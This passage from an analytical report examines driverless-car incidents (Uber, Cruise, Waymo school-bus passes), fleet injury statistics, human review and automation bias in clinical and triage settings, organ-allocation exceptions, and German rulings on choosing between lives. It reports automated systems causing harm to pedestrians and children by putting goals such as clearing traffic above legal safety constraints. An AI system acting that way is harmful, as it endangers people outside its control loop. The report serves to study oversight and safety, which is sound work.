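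The software detected that a bicycle would be in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point, during which the car did not brake hard while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The delay was meant to limit false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the woman with the bicycle. Uber had designed the system to sound a warning and slow gradually in that situation, although hard braking would have softened the impact.

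Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its own system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The delay seems to be a trade-off between smooth driving and the safety of people outside the car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone, not the delay, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The board also criticised the decision not to brake hard when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it. The design relied on an attentive operator to compensate for the software's weaknesses, but Uber did little to make sure operators paid attention. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

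### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. It then moved to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision. Cruise's software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision it detected. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still in view of one of the car's cameras.

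The rule therefore caused further harm because it let Cruise's software move the car based on its best estimate of the collision, without first establishing where the pedestrian was. Being out of traffic is a good proxy for safety only if nobody is under the car. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

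Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and said in its filing that the collision detection software was at fault. Neither the filing nor Exponent described the problem as a badly chosen objective. If the software had classified the collision correctly, the same rule would probably have kept the car still. But besides changing detection, the remedy made the car stay still after more kinds of collision, which protects people even when the software misidentifies what the car has hit.

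### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along its other side. The regulator opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had occurred.

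Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of a software fault described in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to keep the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify it as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it set off again to clear the way. The features predated the fault, which began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how Waymo predicted what other road users intended to do.

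Of the incidents in this section, this one has the clearest link to how a system ranked its goals. The software wrongly predicted that a bus with its stop arm out was about to move, but the error did harm only because moving out of the way could take priority over staying stopped. Waymo's fix reversed that order. Such an order is useful because it should still hold when a prediction is wrong. This explanation comes from Waymo and is not a finding by NHTSA.

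Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last from 14 November, and of no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by 20 November. In a letter to Waymo that day, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its lawyers complained that five had occurred after the company gave an assurance on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the fix, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received it. Later violations are harder to explain this way, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation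 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The best-documented of these took place on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, followed by one more vehicle.

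The remote assistant's answer was wrong, and the car acted on it. The NTSB has not determined the cause, which its own page lists as still under investigation. The trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* headlined its article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the article also describes the investigation as ongoing. A full inquiry could look at why the software referred the question to the assistant, what the assistant could see, and why a one-word answer was enough for the car to proceed. On 3 December, more than a month before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria that the software or a remote assistant used to decide whether a car could proceed past a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

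The January incident suggests that the recall could not have fixed every fault. The recall filing describes a car that sets off because it seems to be in somebody's way, but the car in January waited until a person told it that the signals were off. Both faults lead to the same violation, so no one can tell from a count of violations which fault a repair has removed.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The query may lead to a new recall, but it is not a finding that the first one failed. Waymo replied, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came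 After the Software Fix* (2026), that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March. That would be encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Whether more assertive driving was to blame

Several commentators have linked the school bus incidents to a change in how Waymo's cars drive. Bindley (2025) first reported the change in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, told her that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt traffic and would prevent the service from growing in a city as busy as San Francisco. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The car should not cross a double yellow line, but it should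 not obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now go round the truck as a human driver would.

Bindley's article describes an illegal U-turn and an impatient start at a crosswalk, but doesn't mention school buses. In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggested that Waymo was relying more on end-to-end learning, which can copy human habits. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Waymo says it uses a mixture of methods.

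No investigator has blamed assertive driving, though the connection is plausible. Both changes became noticeable around September 2025, and a feature that keeps the car out of other vehicles' way serves much the same purpose as assertive driving. A stopped bus also resembles, in some respects, a stopped delivery truck, which the car should go round, but going round the bus is dangerous. According to the recall filing, however, a change in prediction caused the fault, and the feature itself was older. Without Waymo's weights, outsiders cannot run the kind of checks that Knox and colleagues ran on academic reward functions.

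### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo wrote that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the pedestrian, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Pedestrians' injuries depend heavily on impact speed, so the lower speed would be a real benefit. But the comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, apparently including the same approach speed.

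NHTSA opened an investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to examine whether the car showed "appropriate caution" before the collision, which happened during drop-off hours with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Even a car that reacts faster than any person may have been driving too fast for the street it was on.

The two claims can both be true. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about the same distance as stopping completely from just under 16 mph. By this rough estimate, if the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her.

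NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. The car was therefore well within the limit when it hit the student. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, but it could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within a few car lengths.

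KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, defending the company. He pointed out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools and many human drivers do not, so a typical driver might have hit the girl much harder. The comparison is fair if the aim is to beat typical drivers. NHTSA's question about caution implies a higher standard, because a careful parent might drive past a queue of cars at drop-off time at 10 mph even if the limit were higher. Both federal investigations began with these facts, and the NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

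### Waymo's injury rates

Researchers assess whether a fleet of driverless cars is safer than the human drivers it replaces by comparing its crashes per mile with human crash rates in the same places, since single cases cannot show this. The main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Waymo's summary reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, regardless of who was at fault.

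Waymo has since published figures for many more miles, 170.7 million in four cities through the end of 2025. The table gives Waymo's rates per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |

By June 2026 the total had passed 270 million miles. Waymo reports that the reduction was still 82% for injury crashes and had grown to 95% for serious crashes.

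Waymo did most of this research itself, and some of its choices are open to dispute. For example, it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.65 and the reduction would still be 73%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance records covering 25.3 million miles, which also found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general.

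There is less evidence on the most serious crashes. Over the miles in the table, human drivers would be expected to have about 38 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. The difference is large, but three crashes are too few to show which kinds of serious crash the cars are worst at avoiding. The human figures also exclude freeways.

### Fewer injuries and a repeated wrong

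In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson responds to parents' complaints by saying that the company's cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because Waymo's injury rates count only crashes. They leave out any car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, however close it comes to a child.

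Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would barely change even if its cars injured several schoolchildren. Over 100 million miles, the rates in the table imply 390 injury crashes for human drivers and 71 for Waymo. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo cars passing school buses caused five more crashes over that distance, each injuring a child. Waymo's total would rise to 76, and its reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. The company could still truthfully say that its cars prevent four in five injury crashes, while exposing schoolchildren to a danger that a car following the law would not create.

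Both facts can be true because an average lets gains in one place offset losses in another. Most of the gains come from ordinary traffic, and children who take the bus also benefit from these whenever they cross a street. Their complaint is about a specific legal protection that applies when they are least able to protect themselves.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times as likely as human drivers to pass a school bus illegally. A reader of his newsletter replied that this may be an acceptable trade-off if driverless cars are much safer overall and worse only in a few rare situations. Austin's figures make that argument stronger than it first looks. The school district wanted Waymo to stop driving for just over eight hours a day, although Cummings described the request as covering only 90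 minutes. Waymo's cars drove about 10.3 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026. If a quarter of those miles fell within the district's hours on school days, Austin's injury rates imply that human drivers covering the same miles would have had about seven more injury crashes than Waymo. None of the recorded school bus violations in Austin injured anyone.

A company that wanted only to minimise expected injuries could therefore have had a reason to refuse. Waymo did refuse, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it believed its software fixes were sufficient. But the estimate compares only driving as before with stopping altogether. Koopman pointed out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Either would have kept most of the benefit. He also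 objected that Waymo was gambling with children's lives, which was "not their gamble to make". This objection holds even if the odds are good, because neither the children nor the school district had agreed to the risk.

An injury rate also describes only the software that drove those miles, and Waymo updates its software often. Its cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the release that made them leave stopped school buses too soon, so that record could not have revealed the fault. The investigation found within months what the software was doing and which rule took precedence. The crash rate could not have shown either, however many miles the cars drove.

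Case reports have their own bias, because incidents are more likely to be recorded in some places than in others. Most of the known school bus incidents come from Austin, where the buses have cameras, and similar ones may have gone unrecorded elsewhere. The reports also don't show how often Waymo cars stop correctly. Human drivers in Austin fail to stop for school buses thousands of times a year, but they also drive far more miles, so the raw counts are not directly comparable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns of a similar problem in comparing driverless incidents with human crashes, because databases of AI incidents include near misses that human drivers would not report to the police.

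The most useful figure would be the number of illegal passes per hundred encounters with stopped school buses, for both Waymo and human drivers. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA told Waymo to provide part of this data, the number of times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA treats the number of incidents Waymo reported as confidential, so outsiders cannot yet calculate Waymo's rate.

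## Studies of human review, overrides and appeals

Human review means that a person can check or override a system's output, or hear an appeal against it. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off was one kind of reviewer, and a doctor who overrules a risk score is another. Reviewers differ widely in what they can see and how much time they have.

| Reviewer | What the review should catch | Time available | Information |
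|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who can override a score | Something about the patient that the score leaves out | Usually minutes | The patient, the record and the score |
| Triage officer or committee away from the bedside | Favouritism and uneven use of a rule | A few minutes per patient | A summary of the record, sometimes without names |
| Appeals panel | A patient whom the rules fit badly, or a rule applied wrongly | Hours to days | A written case from the patient's doctors |
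| Person supervising a machine | A mistake the machine is about to make | Often seconds | A live view, or a question from the machine |

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into two kinds: following wrong advice despite contrary information, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A triage nurse makes the second kind of error by not rechecking a patient the software has rated as low risk.

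Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people incorrect advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small 2026 experiment in which most participants were nurses. On average, participants said they trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones. A clinician's stated distrust of a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the clinician will override it.

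Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40.0% when the software was wrong. This gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a more direct estimate of the harm from a randomised study of 457 clinicians. Systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of its advice did not significantly reduce the loss.

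*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, an older one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The results show that expertise gives only partial protection, but they can't be used to predict how often errors would occur in practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

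Some clinicians defer to AI much less. A 2025 study by Küper and colleagues found that 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which seems to describe the same study, reports that wrong advice still made them less accurate than they were without AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, as well as clinicians who dismissed alerts or trusted the software too little.

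Too little trust matters because an override can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a score is wrong for 10 patients in 100. If a reviewer corrects half of those errors but also overturns one in ten of the 90 correct results, the number of errors rises from 10 to 14. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* summarises two earlier trials that suggest this could happen. In a trial of diagnosis, access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' performance, although the model alone did better than the doctors. In a trial of treatment decisions, the model helped the doctors, but together they did no better than the model alone.

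One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment, this made trainee teachers less likely to follow misleading recommendations. It could plausibly work for a doctor reading a scan, but it suits real-time supervision less well because the supervisor may have no time to form a separate opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and also found signs of over-reliance.

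### Triage committees given the same patients

A triage committee takes the decision away from the doctor at the bedside. During the pandemic, 15 of 26 US state ventilator guidelines recommended one, according to *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*. The states wanted more objective decisions, made by people with no duty to a particular patient, and hoped to spare bedside staff some distress. The other 11 guidelines did not discuss who should decide.

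Two committees that apply a rule objectively should give the same patients the same priority. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight teams from four Dutch hospitals. Under the Dutch guideline, teams first exclude patients who are not ill enough or have too little chance of benefit. They then compare the rest on medical grounds such as frailty and chance of survival, counting a difference in survival only if it exceeds 20%. They break any remaining ties by giving priority to certain healthcare workers, then to younger age groups, and finally by drawing lots.

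Each team ranked eight fictitious patients for intensive-care beds, taking 56 minutes on average. Four teams, one from each hospital, ranked the same set of patients and largely agreed. All four gave the first bed to a 17-year-old who had attempted suicide for the eighth time and the second to a woman who had just given birth. They also gave the next two beds to the same two patients, though one team drew lots to decide the order. The teams that ranked the other set agreed much less.

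| Patient | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 22, eighth suicide attempt | 1st | 6th | 1st | Refused |
| Student, 21, infected at an illegal party | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Woman, 63, no other illness | Refused | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Man, 40, with Down syndrome | 3rd | 3rd | Refused | 4th |
| Intensive-care doctor, 64 | Refused | 4th | Refused | 3rd |
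| Woman, 41, found in a park | Refused | 5th | Refused | Refused |
| Man, 50, with severe brain injury | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Man, 54, awaiting planned surgery | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The teams' priorities in this set seem less similar than Abma and colleagues say. Some of the differences are harmless. Hospital 1 could give an extra oxygen treatment outside intensive care, so the researchers had adjusted its COVID-19 cases, and many refusals meant only that the patient was not yet ill enough. But the guideline gave the 22-year-old the first free bed, while the team at hospital 2 put her last after a long discussion and the team at hospital 4 made its own judgement that her need was not urgent enough. Two teams also gave the man with Down syndrome lower priority because they expected him to take longer to come off a ventilator. The other two discussed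 this but did not count it.

Chance differences in how teams read a patient's record also affected their decisions. The record of a 60-year-old man with pneumonia and HIV did not include a frailty score. Two teams worked one out from details of his home life, such as a bed moved downstairs, and excluded him. The other two did not try to work out a score and would have admitted him if he wanted treatment.

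The 20% threshold was supposed to stop teams from acting on small differences in prognosis, but it depended on the teams' own estimates. In a later discussion, intensive-care doctors said that if one patient wanted to fight and another did not, they might raise an estimated 10% difference to 20%. A reviewer can bypass a constraint this way while appearing to follow it. The intensive-care doctor's estimate was usually decisive, so a group decision could depend mainly on one person.

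Triage committees can be given less information about a patient to reduce bias. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied 41 people in 12 exercises in Washington State. Each team had at least two clinicians and someone with experience in ethics. The teams read a short summary without the patient's name and placed the patient in one of five categories based on the chance of surviving to leave hospital. They were not told how many beds were free.

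Some participants found it hard to make a prognosis without seeing the patient, and one team assumed that a patient of unstated sex was a man. When in doubt, several chose the more hopeful category, and some would have given a pregnant patient higher priority. These choices harm nobody in an exercise, but in a real shortage, moving one patient up a category could cause another to lose a bed. The ethicists helped by asking whether the team had treated an earlier patient the same way. Washington has since adopted protocols for such teams, though the state's Department of Health expects them to keep changing (*Triage Teams Operational Guidebook*, 2022).

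### A committee in a real shortage

*Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* (Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee that a hospital in Alcorcón, near Madrid, used between 19 March and 14 April 2020. The committee met 19 times and assessed 181 patients, typically nine per meeting with five doctors present. It made most decisions in advance, so that staff would know whom to treat if a patient got worse. It judged that 106 patients were not candidates for advanced life support at that time and that 75 were.

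Staff nearly always followed the committee's advice. Of the 24 patients who later received life support, 22 had been candidates. Herreros and colleagues conclude that the committee used objective criteria, because the candidates were younger and had fewer other illnesses. These differences show that the committee followed its criteria on average, but with only one committee, the study can't show whether another would have chosen the same patients. A month later, 22.4% of the non-candidates and 14.9% of the candidates had died. Because the non-candidates were already older and sicker, the difference doesn't show how many of them life support would have saved.

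The patients and their relatives took almost no part in these decisions. Triage teams under the Dutch guideline do not speak to patients or families either. A committee can therefore check a doctor's judgement without giving the patient any way to contest it.

### Appeals to join the UK liver list

The UK's National Appeals Panel hears cases from liver patients who do not meet the national criteria for a transplant. It decides who may join the waiting list but does not change anyone's rank on it. Approved patients compete under the usual rules, although those approved as "super-urgent" join the group that receives offers first. The appeals route proposed in the 2025 review of the liver scheme would let patients challenge their rank.

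The patient's transplant centre submits a written case. Each of the UK's seven centres except the submitting one has one vote, and four votes are enough for approval. The panel normally looks for a better than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year without a transplant, or a very poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. Super-urgent appeals get an answer within 12 hours and others within five working days.

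Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals. It approved 128 and declined 19, and centres withdrew two. It approved all ten appeals for children, 93% of the super-urgent appeals for adults and 80% of the other adult appeals. Of the 118 approved adults, 95 received a transplant. Ten of the rest became too ill while waiting, and at least two died on the list.

Of the 95 adults who had transplants, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% nationally for non-urgent first transplants. The panel's patients were young, with a median age of 39, which probably helped, but nearly half were super-urgent and a fifth had already had at least one transplant. The results are good evidence that the standard criteria exclude some people who do well. They can't show that the panel picks better candidates than those criteria do, because the two groups of patients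 differ.

It is harder to know whether the 19 refusals were right. Twelve of those patients had cancer, and none of the 19 received a transplant after the appeal, so nobody can compare their survival with and without one. Very good survival among approved patients might mean that the panel is too strict. The appeals, about 15 a year, came from centres that thought they had a strong case, and they leave out patients whose doctors never appealed.

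Appeals panels in crisis triage plans usually have a narrower task. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* describes a committee that mainly checks whether staff applied the criteria correctly and gives a binding answer within about a day. Patients can receive intensive care while they wait for the decision. Such a committee could correct an addition error in a SOFA score, but it would not help a patient whose correctly added score overstated their risk because of long-standing kidney disease, since the error comes from the criteria themselves.

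### Exceptions that change a patient's rank in the United States

The US allocates donor livers largely by a score of medical urgency, based on a patient's risk of dying within three months on the waiting list. According to *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS*, from the US organ transplant network (OPTN), a hospital that thinks this score understates a patient's urgency can ask the National Liver Review Board for a higher "exception" score. Reviewers from a national pool of liver specialists then decide. Some common diagnoses have standard exceptions that need no review, and the network has proposed recommended scores for others.

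After the national board replaced regional ones, decisions became faster, and patients with and without exceptions had comparable outcomes on the waiting list. The comparable outcomes are weak evidence that the exceptions are about the right size, but they do not show whether some groups get exceptions more easily.

*High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined adults who joined the US heart transplant list between October 2018 and May 2025. A 2018 reform had expanded the list to six priority levels, partly to reduce the need for exceptions, but exceptions still rose to between 30% and 40% of listings. Regional boards approved 96.9% of the 32,714 exception requests.

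A heart patient moves up the waiting list as soon as the hospital requests it, and a board reviews the request afterwards. The boards received requests after a median of three days. By then, 3,007 of the 11,508 patients with requests (26.1%) already had a new heart, including 174 whose requests were later refused. For the 163 of those 174 hearts with complete records, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 11,374 other candidates could have received an offer first. Each heart can go to only one person, so the number of people who lost a transplant is much closer to 163.

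Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before the patient moves up. The argument against this is that it would cause delay, and 124 patients died or became too ill for a transplant before the boards received their requests. The UK panel can answer an urgent appeal within 12 hours, but it hears about 15 appeals a year, while the American heart boards receive nearly 5,000 requests. The American boards could perhaps start with requests for the highest priority, which made up only 7.9% of the total.

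Access to exceptions depends heavily on the hospital. Some hospitals requested them for none of their patients and others for all, and the median hospital requested them for 25.9%. Patients with exceptions have been less likely to die waiting than patients who met the standard criteria, which suggests that many exceptions gave patients more priority than their urgency warranted. Race and age did not differ significantly between patients whose requests were all approved and those with a refusal, but men made up a slightly larger share of the patients with a refusal (77.3%) than of those whose requests were all approved (72.8%). The comparison includes only patients whose hospitals requested an exception, so it cannot show whether hospitals request them more readily for some groups.

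A doctor who requests an exception is doing the best for one patient, to the detriment of strangers further down the list. If most hospitals request exceptions, patients at the hospitals that don't are at a disadvantage. The UK rule against voting on one's own patient guards against part of this problem.

### What the 2026 reviews of AI triage tools found

Human review matters most where software misses urgent cases, but researchers know little about how often that happens in general practice. Online consultation requests in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, though not all online consultation services use AI. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier review of 22 AI triage studies. Only three concerned primary care, and none of those used real patient data.

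*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, October 2026), a wider review of prospective studies with real patients, found only four eligible studies. All four studies tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees rather than tools that use machine learning or generative AI.

The tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they should have. These figures are hard to compare because each study defined a missed case differently. Although the tool in a Finnish study gave 17.2% of patients a lower urgency than a nurse did, the study classed 97.6% of its results as safe because most of those differences did not change whether the patient was judged to need urgent care. A Dutch study had 4,456 respondents but compared the advice with a nurse's for only 126. Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies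 and estimated that the tools under-rated the urgency of 5% of cases, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 92%.

None of the four studies measured harm to patients directly or compared accuracy between social groups, although three had recorded age and sex. For example, a tool could miss many more urgent cases among patients who describe their symptoms in a second language, and these studies would not reveal it.

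There are more studies of emergency departments. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) included 27 studies of digital triage and combined four on predicting critical illness in adults. The AI models had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for conventional triage in the same studies. But a hospital can't tell from an AUC how many patients a model will miss at a given cut-off. Of the 14 studies of prediction models, six had a high risk of bias and only one had a low risk.

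Ashour and colleagues also estimate that AI could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These estimates are projections from a model with assumed rates of illness, and the review's suggestion that some minority groups would benefit is also a projection.

People working without AI also miss cases. In *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, staff at Heidelberg University Hospital sorted 91 simulated casualties and got 75.4% right. They spent about a minute on each of the most urgent patients and gave 11.6% of them too low a priority. Sorting casualties in a disaster exercise is very different from sorting a GP's inbox, but a fair test of any triage tool would compare its misses with those of staff who see the same patients.

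### When a reviewer can do better than the score

The best argument for review is that nobody can write rules that cover every patient. The UK panel approved people with rare metabolic diseases or complications of earlier transplants, and most of those who received livers did well. Review can also give the affected person someone who must explain the decision and can change it. And it can improve the rules, since repeated approvals for the same disease are a reason to add it to the standard criteria.

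In the Dutch exercise, the teams' freedom to consider the whole patient also let them count a young woman's repeated suicide attempts against her. Greater consistency would have protected her, but strict consistency would also have kept the UK panel's patients off the list. It seems reasonable to let reviewers depart from a rule if they must give a reason they would also accept for the next patient.

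Review can also leave someone with the blame but very little control, as arguably happened to the Uber operator in Tempe. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work suggesting that a reviewer needs to do more than be present. They must understand enough to judge the output, have enough attention to spare, and have both the authority to change it and a real opportunity to step in. Sarah Meredith's doctors knew their patient well but had no authority to override the liver score. Even a clinician with full authority may lack the attention if they have 30 other patients to see.

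Urgency makes these conditions harder to meet. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, reviewed 33 papers and found that few considered how urgency should affect the standards for using AI. They suggest that urgency could justify more flexible standards in some emergencies, while the high stakes could justify stricter ones. A safe default, such as staying stopped beside a school bus, can give a person supervising a car time to check. Hospitals can assess patients before they need life support, as the Alcorcón committee did.

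Hospitals can test their reviewers before a shortage by giving two committees the same anonymous records. This takes a few hours and puts no patient at risk. If the committees disagree, either the rule is unclear or a committee is using a rule of its own.

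## Laws and ethics guidance on choosing between lives

Triage committees can interpret the same rule differently, and engineers need a basis for deciding how much weight to give injuries. Since 2006, courts, parliaments and official ethics bodies have tried to settle what doctors and designers may do. Most of their texts forbid choosing between lives on the basis of disability, and many also forbid using age. They are much less clear about whether saving five people can justify killing one.

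### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

A 2005 German law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this down on 15 February 2006. The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects for saving others, which violates the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. They rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects every life equally, however short the time it has left. They also found that the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way. The dignity objection did not apply to a plane with only the attackers on board.

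The court's idea of using someone is broader than the one in the trolley literature. Shooting down the plane would have saved the people on the ground even if the passengers had vanished, so by Thomson's test the plan does not use them. The judges objected to the state disposing of innocent people's lives, whether or not the plan needed them on board.

### What the German ethics commission allowed

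In 2016 Germany's transport ministry, then the BMVI, appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 experts to write rules for self-driving cars. The commission's 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, contains 20 rules. Under these rules, when an accident is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It must not consider personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

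Two sentences of the same rule seem to conflict on how the number of people harmed should count. The first is "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." According to the next, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries" "may be justifiable".

The commission reconciled them by distinguishing a policy made in advance from a choice between known people. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a policy of minimising casualties can be in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. In the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member used the same argument to distinguish such programming from the aircraft case, where the people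 on the plane are already identifiable.

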